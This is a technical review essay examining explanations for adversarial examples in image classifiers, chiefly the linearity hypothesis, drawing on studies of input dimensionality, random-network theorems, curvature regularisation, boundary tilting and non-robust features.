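There is better evidence that the cause is training rather than size itself. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that this doesn't reduce the best achievable robustness, because any classifier for the small digits can handle the large ones by averaging each block first, and an attacker then needs the same typical change per pixel as before. Ordinarily trained classifiers nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digits grew. For adversarially trained classifiers, each doubling of the side length doubled the Euclidean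 length of the change they could withstand, so the change per pixel stayed the same, as the theorem predicts.

Leftover random weights may not be the main reason that ordinary training fails here. In simulations, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that small initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly, and that vulnerability still grew with the number of unneeded dimensions. They argue that training itself puts weight on uninformative inputs, because such weights can serve as extra biases. In one experiment, they surrounded handwritten digits with a plain grey border. A border pixel has the same value in every image, so its weight only adds a constant to the unit's output, but an attacker can change the pixel. As they widened the border, smaller changes were enough to fool the network, until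 the effect levelled off.

### Photographs with real detail

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that the larger inputs contained fine detail that enlarging small images by copying pixels would not add. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI generators, whose pictures the networks had to tell apart. They trained 192 networks across four architectures, each with no defence, adversarial training, or one of two methods that clean up the image before classification.

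For each network, the researchers measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, then compared the most robust network at each resolution. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the required change fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures. Forcing a particular wrong answer also became easier.

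The number of inputs rises 39-fold over this range, so if the tolerable change per pixel fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, its square would also fall 39-fold. The square fell by less than that in the most robust networks. Among the undefended networks for food and generated pictures, the fall ranged from less than sevenfold to more than 130-fold. Vulnerability clearly grows with resolution in this study, but the results are too scattered to confirm a square-root law.

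These results also count against explanations based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, including one by Shafahi and colleagues. In these theories, if the images of each class are spread widely enough through the space of possible inputs, almost all of them must lie close to the boundary of any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of that space each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of inputs grew. With these volumes, Shafahi and colleagues' formula for the minimum probability of an adversarial example gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples exist. The volumes are rough because fitting the boxes meant generating at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open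 whether the growth in vulnerability comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the design of networks.

Adversarial training removed the dependence on size for copied pixels, but here the adversarially trained networks also became easier to fool at higher resolution, possibly because of the extra detail. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) constructs a task in which every input is a faint, noisy copy of the number to be predicted. Each copy gets fainter as more are added, which keeps the overall size of the input the same. The best possible linear predictor gives each of n inputs a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. As n grows, its ordinary error falls towards zero, but ‖w‖₁ is $\sqrt{n}$, so its error under a max-norm attack grows without limit, even with no flaw in training.

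This result depends on holding ε fixed while each input's signal weakens as more inputs are added. If each input kept its strength, weights of 1/n would be enough, and ‖w‖₁ would stay at 1. Fine detail in photographs could well resemble the weakening inputs, since each additional pixel adds little information about the class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make a related suggestion about AI-generated pictures, where the effect was largest and the networks probably relied on weak cues.

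In another of Ribeiro and Schön's examples, adding inputs made a linear model more robust to attacks with a Euclidean limit and less robust to attacks with a max-norm limit. Of all the weights that fit the data, the model used those with the smallest Euclidean length. This length fell as inputs were added, but ‖w‖₁ did not. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* gives an upper bound on the damage from this mismatch between the two norms, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

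Vulnerability can differ greatly between datasets even when the number of inputs is almost the same. Shafahi and colleagues compared handwritten digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 inputs) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 inputs). The networks trained on photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

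## Are deep networks linear enough for the explanation to hold?

The arithmetic for a single linear unit is undisputed, but a deep network is not a linear unit. For the linearity explanation to hold, a network must behave almost linearly over the distance that an attack moves an image, and its slope over that distance must be steep enough that a small change in the image makes a large change in the output. Near-linearity alone is not enough, because a network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly linear, yet no attack can change its output.

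Here, "almost linearly" means that the gradient at the original image predicts the effect of an attack well. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given image. The network computes a single weighted sum of the pixels until a unit switches, and then it computes a different one. The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a linear piece, and the gradient is the same everywhere within it. The prediction works well if the attack stays inside one piece, or if it crosses thousands of pieces whose gradients are nearly equal. If the gradients differ a lot from piece to piece, the prediction can be badly wrong, even though the network is exactly linear within each piece.

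### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues expected deep networks to be nearly linear because engineers design them that way. Nearly linear networks are easier to train, which is one reason ReLUs are popular, as are maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. Even when engineers use units with an S-shaped response curve, they tune the network so that the units mostly stay on the straight middle part of the curve.

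The main experimental evidence offered for the linearity explanation was that FGSM works almost as well on deep networks as on linear classifiers. At an ε of 0.25, a maxout network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, compared with 99.9% for a linear classifier. The maxout network was also more confident in its mistakes, at 97.6% on average compared with 79.3%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε at about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong.

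So the gradient at the original image is still a useful guide at the edge of the budget, which is a weaker claim than near-linearity. In the 10,000-pixel example, an attacker with only 60% of the signs right still moved the output twenty times as far as random noise would. An error rate also doesn't show whether the loss rose by the predicted amount, and a budget of 0.25 is large enough that the attack can succeed even when the prediction is bad.

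They also plotted the maxout network's ten class scores for one image of a 4 while varying ε. The scores followed conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, but weaker evidence of near-linearity. A maxout network is made of straight pieces by construction, so only their apparent length is informative, and a plot over a wide range of ε can hide small bends close to the image, where a small attack happens.

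For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose output for a class is high only near a stored point. FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They also tested the models on random noise. The maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the noise images, the linear classifier did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network did so for none.

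The RBF network, a very nonlinear model, therefore avoided confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, as the linearity explanation predicts. But it still got more than half of the altered digits wrong. FGSM also relies on the model being nearly linear, so an attack with many small steps might have fooled the RBF network more often. And RBF networks generalise poorly. When the researchers tried deeper networks with similar units, every model that resisted the attacks had a high error rate on its training data.

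The last piece of evidence concerns why different models make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, they have similar effective weights, and the same change to an input fools them all. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. On examples that it and the maxout network both got wrong, the linear classifier chose the maxout network's wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

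A model that picked at random from the nine wrong digits would agree with the deep network 11% of the time, so even the RBF network's figure is high. Part of the agreement presumably arises because some digits look alike. The additional 30 percentage points for the linear classifier suggest that many of the deep network's errors have a linear component. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded roughly the same, and acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes. However, two models can learn similar things from a dataset without either being nearly linear near a particular image.

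### What mathematicians have proved about random networks

The theory is much cleaner for untrained networks. The unit with 10,000 weights of ±0.01 shows the basic idea. Its output on an unrelated input of +1s and −1s is typically about 1 in size. Its weight vector has a Euclidean length of 1, so a step of length 1 against the weights cancels an output of 1, and a slightly longer step reverses its sign. The input has a length of 100, so the step is only 1% of the input's length, or $1/\sqrt{n}$ of it for n inputs.

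Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the same holds for most ReLU networks with random weights if each layer is much narrower than the one before. An attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps reverses the sign of the output after travelling about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors. This distance agrees with the lower bound in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*.

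*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs and shows that one gradient step is enough. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends it to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves it for other nonlinearities. It also argues for this kind of theorem over the geometric ones, which can show that adversarial examples are everywhere but don't explain why a method as crude as FGSM finds them.

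In the one-step proofs, near-linearity does most of the work. Bubeck and colleagues show that three things are very likely for a random network and an input of length $\sqrt{n}$:

- The output is of ordinary size, around 1.
- The gradient's length is also around 1.
- The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$.

The error of the linear prediction is at most the predicted change times the largest relative change in the gradient along the step. If the gradient changes by no more than 10%, the prediction is off by at most 10%, and a step slightly longer than the predicted one will reverse the sign.

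A ReLU network can be almost linear over moderate distances even though it is made of a huge number of linear pieces. Bubeck and colleagues' set-up has 10,000 inputs and a million hidden ReLU units. If the input moves by a distance of 1 in a direction chosen without looking at the weights, then by a rough calculation each unit has about a 0.3% chance of switching on or off, so the input crosses some 3,200 boundaries between pieces. But the units that switch have unrelated weights, so their effects on the gradient largely cancel, and the gradient changes by only about 8% of its length.

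For ReLU networks of this kind, the attacker doesn't need the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues note that they could have used a single direction for all inputs, computed from the weights alone by multiplying each hidden unit's input weights by its output weight and adding up the results.

In Daniely and Schacham's proof, by contrast, the attacker recomputes the gradient continually, so the gradient can change direction freely as long as its length stays above a minimum along the path. A steep slope all the way to the boundary is enough for an adversarial example, so the function doesn't have to be nearly linear.

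These results do not hold at every depth. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which rules out adversarial examples. They left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) covers "lazy" training, in which a very wide network learns its task while each unit's weights barely move from their random starting values. Wang and colleagues proved that a single gradient step of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the input's length still fools every two-layer ReLU network trained this way, however well it generalises. In their experiments, accuracy under attack increased as they let the weights move further from where they started. The theorem therefore applies least to networks whose weights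 change a lot in training, which are the ones people would most like to know about.

Daniely and Schacham tested a few trained networks, with two to eight layers, on telling odd digits from even ones. They scaled every digit to a length of 28, for which the theory suggests an adversarial example at a distance of around 1. They found one within a few units for most digits. These distances fit the theory, but the experiment didn't test whether near-linearity was the reason.

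### Counting the pieces in trained networks

A 2019 paper tested this directly with ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every linear piece along the straight line between two inputs. It compared the line from each image to a misclassified FGSM version with a line in a random direction. A strict reading of the linearity explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same piece, so the line between them would cross no boundaries between pieces.

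It crossed a great many. For a picture of a bird that the attack turned into a "cat", the network had about 213 pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction and 129 in a random one. The team also repeated the counts for networks trained to resist attacks, either with projected gradient descent or with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness. These are the median ratios:

| Comparison of the number of pieces | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
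|---|---|---|
| FGSM direction ÷ random direction, ordinary training | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Ordinary training ÷ DiffAI, FGSM direction | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary training ÷ projected gradient descent, FGSM direction | 0.88 | 1.48 |

The attack direction usually crossed more pieces than a random one, but not for about a quarter of the digits. The team concluded that robust training gives networks up to five times fewer pieces. That figure matches the upper quartile for DiffAI on CIFAR-10, but the typical reduction was about threefold. Networks trained with projected gradient descent had only a third fewer pieces on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits they had slightly more than ordinary networks.

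A large number of pieces is weak evidence against linearity, because random networks can have thousands of pieces and still be almost linear. Goodfellow and colleagues never claimed that an attack stays on one piece, and their plot showed several. The ExactLine team recognised that the strict reading is too strong, so they also compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradients on all the other pieces along the line. The difference, averaged over all the images they tested and with more weight given to longer pieces, was over 250%. In the random network above it would be around 8%.

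This is the strongest evidence against the linearity explanation, because it contradicts near-linearity in the looser sense too. A defender could reply that the gradient can vary by any amount along the attack as long as the average slope is steep, because the change in the output is the average slope multiplied by the distance.

The 250% figure doesn't refute this reply, because it is compatible with both a small change in the slope along the attack direction and a slope of zero. Suppose it means that the gap between the two gradients is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. Only the part of the gap that lies along the attack direction matters to the attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so a gap unrelated to the attack typically changes that slope by only about 6%. But if the gap has a component directly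 against the attack that is roughly a third of its length, the slope falls to zero.

Another problem with the reply is that it can hardly be false. Whenever an attack succeeds, the average slope along it must have been steep enough, whatever the cause. The team had picked lines that ended in a misclassification, so the reply was bound to hold for all of them. The slope at the original image explains an attack's success only if it predicts the average slope along the attack. Testing this requires measuring the change along the attack itself.

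### How far does the linear prediction hold?

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, made this measurement on current image encoders, including ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed how the features would change if the encoder were linear. They then changed the image by increasing amounts and recorded the amount at which the features' actual change first differed from the prediction by more than 10%. They express these amounts in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change per pixel of one brightness step out of 255.

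In random directions, the median distance at which an encoder departed from the linear prediction ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. For comparison, rounding an image to 8 bits changes it by about 0.29 grey levels. In the direction where the linear prediction is most sensitive, every encoder departed from it within 0.1 grey levels on at least 90% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on GoogLeNet moved each pixel by one grey level, so an attack of that size on a current encoder would normally go well beyond the range where the linear prediction is accurate.

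Beyond that range, the prediction is too high in the direction that should do the most damage according to the linearity explanation. The linear prediction for the most sensitive direction is 130 to 220 times as large as for a random one. But at about one grey level, the features moved by at most 18% of the predicted distance, and by only 2% for CLIP. Scaling the range of 130 to 220 by CLIP's fraction makes its most sensitive direction only about three to five times as effective as the linear prediction for a random direction. An attacker could do better, since the best direction for a step of one grey level need not be the most sensitive direction at the image. The shortfall helps explain why attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step work better than FGSM.

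Two published methods give more support to the linear explanation at shorter distances. DeepFool is an attack that treats the classifier as linear, computes the nearest point where its answer should change, and overshoots that point by 2%. The overshoot is so small that the step fails if the slope is even slightly lower than predicted. On four classifiers, the first step changed the answer for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, but the relevant difference in scores moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount in the median image. Two to four steps were usually enough to change the answer, even when the first step went beyond the range where the linear prediction was accurate.

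The other method, ODIN, uses a step like FGSM's to help detect unfamiliar images. Its step of 0.36 grey levels changed the network's confidence by a median of 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, and the change was in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of the images.

For changes of up to a third of a grey level, the gradient at the image gives the right direction of change almost every time, and the right size to within a factor of about three. I would call that a partial success for the linearity explanation at very small budgets. Most experiments on adversarial examples use budgets of several grey levels or more. At those budgets the gradient may still find a good direction, but the sum $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$ does not reliably estimate how much the loss increases.

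The measurements also bear on the question Bartlett and colleagues left open. Before training, ConvNeXt-T followed its linear prediction for 13.2 grey levels in random directions, and ViT-S/16 for 6.9. After training, these distances were 0.12 and 0.16. ResNet-50's distance was already short before training, at 0.26, and fell to 0.15. Szymkowiak and colleagues tracked a ConvNeXt-T through training and found that most of the fall happened within the first pass through the data. At least for these networks, training removes much of the near-linearity that the theorems about random networks rely on.

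### Why a straighter loss can be safer

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that making networks more linear made them harder to fool, whereas it should make them easier to fool if near-linearity causes adversarial examples. Adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the input moves, and so made the network behave more linearly. When they trained networks with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples, they got about the same robustness.

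Part of the reason is simple. An attacker gains from the slope at the image and also from any upward bend beyond it:

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H \eta$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the image, and that over the length of the attack the slope adds 0.1 and the curvature adds 2. Someone who checks only the gradient would expect the loss to rise to 0.2 and think the image is safe, but the loss rises to 2.2.

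The loss, as usually defined, can't fall below zero. If it were perfectly linear across the whole budget, any rise in one direction would equal the fall in the opposite direction, so the loss could at most double. An image with a loss of 0.01 could then reach at most 0.02, and the network would still classify it correctly.

A linear classifier can be easy to fool and still have a curved loss, because only its score is linear. Suppose that the score is 5 in favour of the right class, which gives a logistic loss of 0.0067, and that an attack shifts the score by 10, to −5. The loss rises by 5.0, but extrapolating from its slope at the original image gives a rise of only 0.067, about 75 times too little. For a given score, the curvature of this loss is proportional to the squared length of the weights, so penalising the curvature also penalises large weights.

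The apparent contradiction goes away because the linearity explanation is best understood as a claim about scores, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' penalty acts on the loss. Their result still counts against one of Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestions, that resisting attacks would require more nonlinear models that are harder to train.

Others have penalised departures from linearity in different ways. According to Szymkowiak and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2019) penalised the difference between the loss near an image and its linear prediction. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network. This bound can also certify that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer. For example, if the correct class leads by 1 and the lead falls with a slope of 1, a network with no curvature is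 safe up to a distance of 1. If the slope can steepen by as much as 4 per unit of distance, the guarantee only reaches 0.5.

Szymkowiak and colleagues' measurements complicate the claim that adversarial training makes networks more linear. In adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, the linear prediction held over a distance of 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels, however strong the training. But the slope was much shallower at the strongest setting, where the predicted response to a random change was about 41 times smaller than at the weakest. The claim and the measurements can both be right. If the slope and the curvature both shrink 41-fold, the loss surface is much flatter in absolute terms, but the curvature is unchanged relative to the slope, so the linear prediction fails at the same distance. On this evidence, the shallower slope contributes more to robustness than any improvement in linearity.

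### When one-step training fails

Adversarial training takes less compute with FGSM, which needs only one step per image, than with an attack that needs many. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM examples in 2014, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues point out that Mądry and colleagues later showed that attacks with several steps still fool networks trained this way.

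FGSM training is weak because it checks the loss at only one point, a full step away from the image. The network can lower the loss there by becoming less steep, which is what the trainer wants. But the loss can also be low there because it bends, for example rising to 3 halfway along the step and falling back to 0.1 at the end. FGSM would then miss the high loss in the middle, but an attacker who takes smaller steps would find it.

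Once the loss has started to bend like this, training does little to correct it, because the FGSM examples are now easy and no longer push the network towards a shallower slope. Robustness to multi-step attacks can then collapse abruptly while the error rate under FGSM stays low. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Szymkowiak and colleagues list Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who studied fast adversarial training in 2020, among the researchers who attribute failures of their methods at least partly to errors in the linear prediction.

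A network in this state is far from linear around its training images but still easy to fool. Adversarial examples can therefore occur without near-linearity, although it may still explain many of them in ordinary networks. FGSM training needs near-linearity to work reliably, because it relies on one step to find a change close to the worst one.

A remedy is to penalise the bend itself. *SORA* (2026) describes one such penalty, ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024. It picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget around a training image, and a random point $x_c$ on the line between them, a fraction α of the way from $x_a$ to $x_b$. The penalty is

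$$\left|\,J(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,J(x_a) - \alpha\,J(x_b)\,\right|^2$$

The penalty is zero if the loss is linear between the two points. If they fell at the two ends of the hump described above, with $x_c$ in the middle, the penalty would be (3 − 0.1)², or about 8.4. Computing the penalty takes three forward passes, and adding it to training reduces catastrophic overfitting even with large budgets and long training runs.

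## Why do learned weights leave a unit open to small changes?

A linear unit can have thousands of inputs and still have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin showed this by training a linear support vector machine on two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the machine classified new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and roughly equal on the right.

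Suppose those equal weights are 1. A black right half gives a sum of 0, a white one gives 5,000, and the boundary lies at 2,500. A coordinated change of 0.02 per pixel raises the sum by ε‖w‖₁ = 100, which is only 4% of the way to the boundary. Reaching the boundary takes a change of 0.5 per pixel, which turns the black half mid-grey, and a person could not say which class that image belongs to either.

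So linearity leaves a unit open to small changes only when the unit's learned rule differs from the rule that determines the right answer, as in Petersen and Zech's comparison of two linear rules.

The gap need not show up on test data. In another of their examples, every natural input lies on a single line in the direction of the correct weights, but the learned weights are almost at right angles to that line. If the learned weights' component in the correct direction is 1% of their length, the classifier still gets every natural input right, but its boundary is 100 times closer to each input than the correct boundary is.

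Researchers have traced this vulnerability to overfitting, to weak but real evidence in the data, and to weights that training never changes. Overlap between features inside a network may be another cause, but the first three can all arise in a single unit that reads raw pixels.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin, who had already objected that a unit's ordinary output grows along with the attack, proposed that overfitting leaves learned weights open to small changes. They compared a linear classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which averages the training images in each of two classes and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. This classifier is also linear, and its weights are the difference between the two averages. The deviation angle δ is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors.

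If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the class averages, the distance from either average to the boundary is proportional to cos δ. When δ is 0°, an attacker has to move an average image halfway to the other average. When δ is 81°, the attacker only has to move it 16% as far.

A large angle need not cost any accuracy. Suppose we tilt a classifier's boundary by turning its weights towards a direction in which natural images hardly vary. If the images follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, the share that changes class is

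$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

Here $v_z$ is the variance of the images along the low-variance direction, and $v_\perp$ is their variance along the rest of the weight vector. The angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ measure how far the weights lean towards the low-variance direction before and after the tilt.

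In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variances are $v_\perp = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, and the weight vector tilts from 10% of a right angle to 90%. The two arctangents are about 0.0002 and 0.0063, so only 0.2% of the images change class. But the distance from the class averages to the boundary shrinks more than sixfold if the rest of the weight vector points along the difference between those averages. If the variance along the tilt is exactly zero, no image changes class.

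This shows that tilting barely reduces accuracy, but not why training would cause it. To find out, Tanay and Griffin returned to their half-noise images and replaced 5% of them with pure noise. Nobody can tell which class a pure-noise image came from, so the best possible error rate is 2.5%. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the deviation angle was 3% of a right angle. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image, including the pure-noise ones, and the angle rose to 97%. By the cosine rule, the change needed to fool it was about 21 times smaller. The adversarial changes were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

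Tanay and Griffin found a similar pattern with handwritten 3s and 7s. As they weakened the penalty, the deviation angle rose from 4.8% of a right angle to 92%. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so part of the tilt improved the classifier and the rest was overfitting. The overfitted weights relied mostly on directions in which the images varied little.

They suspected that the adversarial examples of deep networks come from a nonlinear version of this overfitting. But another of their experiments suggests that strong tilting can occur without poor test results. They rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training and chose the penalty that gave the best performance. The resulting classifier got 1.2% of test digits wrong, slightly better than without rescaling, yet its deviation angle in the original pixel space was 95% of a right angle. Its largest weights were on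 pixels near the edge of the image, which rarely vary, so an attacker could change the answer without altering the digit.

### Adding up weak evidence

A unit can also be vulnerable because its weights suit the task well. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which most of the evidence is spread thinly over many inputs. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and there are 10,000 inputs, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single input matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

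The sum of all the inputs is far more reliable. Its average is 300 times the label and its standard deviation is 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.06 against the label, the average becomes −300 times the label, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%.

Boundary tilting can't explain this failure. The unit weights all inputs equally, as the nearest centroid classifier does here, so its deviation angle is zero. It even meets Tanay and Griffin's strict condition for having no adversarial examples, which is that reflecting either class in the boundary produces exactly the other class.

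The two papers disagree about this unit because they define the right answer differently. After the attack, the 10,000 inputs look exactly like inputs from the other class, so the unit's new answer is reasonable. It counts as a mistake only if something else still indicates the original label. Tsipras and colleagues therefore include one more input, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A change of 0.06 can't reverse this input's sign. The input represents the visible shape that a person would rely on.

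A classifier that uses only this strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better when there is no attack, it has to use the weak inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The limit holds even with unlimited training data, because it comes from the task.

Adversarial training removes the weak inputs because an attacker can make them count against the right answer. An input whose average is 0.03 times the label adds, on average, 0.03 times its weight to the evidence for the right answer, and an attacker can subtract ε times its weight. Once ε exceeds 0.03, the attacker can subtract more than the input adds. In linear classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated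 with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels, it resisted attacks better than the adversarially trained one.

Some of the weak evidence in real training sets is accidental. In a set of 10,000 examples, an input unrelated to the label will typically have a correlation of about 0.01 with it by chance. Ordinary training uses these chance correlations too, so it can be hard to distinguish the use of real weak evidence from overfitting.

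Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, applied the same idea to networks that classify photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst change the budget allows. They argue that ordinary networks rely on many features that are useful but not robust, because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

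For a linear feature, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, split robust usefulness into two terms. For a max-norm budget it is

$$\text{correlation with the label} \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{\sigma_a}$$

where $a$ is the feature's list of weights and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of its weighted sum on natural data. In the task with 10,000 inputs, adding them all up raises the correlation from 0.03 to 0.95, but it also raises the ratio from 1 to 32. The sum is far more useful than any single input, yet it stops being useful at the same budget, 0.03.

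Tilting adds weight along a low-variance direction, which increases $\lVert a \rVert_1$ in the ratio but hardly changes $\sigma_a$ or the correlation. Goh used photographs of trucks and frogs to make two kinds of fragile feature. One combined many fragile features, each only slightly useful, and the other combined a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Both count as useful and non-robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, although the fragile part of the second contains no information about the label.

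### Directions the data never use

Training can also fail to remove weights that it should. When gradient descent processes a training example, it changes a linear unit's weights by a multiple of that example's inputs. If an input is zero in every example, its weight never changes. More generally, training never changes the weights in any direction perpendicular to all the training data, so they keep their random initial values in those directions.

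Suppose half of the inputs to a 10,000-pixel unit are zero in every training and test image, and their weights stay at their initial values of ±0.01. These weights don't affect the unit's output on any of those images, but an attacker who changes only these 5,000 inputs, each by ε = 0.02, can move the output by 1.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If a fixed share of the input dimensions is unused and a fixed share of the hidden units is active, the gradient in the unused directions has a minimum length that doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. With both shares at one half, that minimum is about 0.35, so a change of length about 3 can be enough to cancel an output of about 1. That change is small compared with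 an input of 10,000 entries of size about 1, which has a length of about 100.

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so the paper also constructs one. A single direction, computed from the initial weights that remain after training, works for every input in the data's subspace, although the distance an input must move varies. The proof requires at least about 32 times as many unused dimensions as hidden units, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, so it applies only to very narrow networks. It also assumes that only the first layer is trained.

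A penalty on squared weights solves the problem in this setting. It shrinks the unused weights by the same proportion at every step, and nothing in the data pushes them back up. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps. This probably explains why Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines, which have such a penalty, never tilted along completely flat directions, where weight increases the penalty without helping to fit the training data.

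Real images vary at least slightly in almost every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% is spread over the other dimensions, so training can still change the weights along them, as it did for the uninformative inputs in Haldar and colleagues' simulations.

### How much of image space counts as a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than from the network's weights. They propose that this set spreads through so much of image space that every image lies close to it.

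To sample the set, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio:

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction, and D if every direction has the same variance.

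For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the samples filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the samples filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the photographs filled about 20. For CLIP, which matches images to text, the figure was over 135,000 dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

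In a test of the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, which were farther from random images. The sets of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' classes, whose sets had 80 to 140 dimensions, some samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

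The sampling method may produce part of the correlation. The samples start as random noise, which already fills nearly every dimension. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to the noise is enough to reach 90%, so the samples keep almost all of their original dimensions. A robust network requires a larger change, which is likely to give the samples more in common. If so, the participation ratio is partly another measure of how easy the network is to fool.

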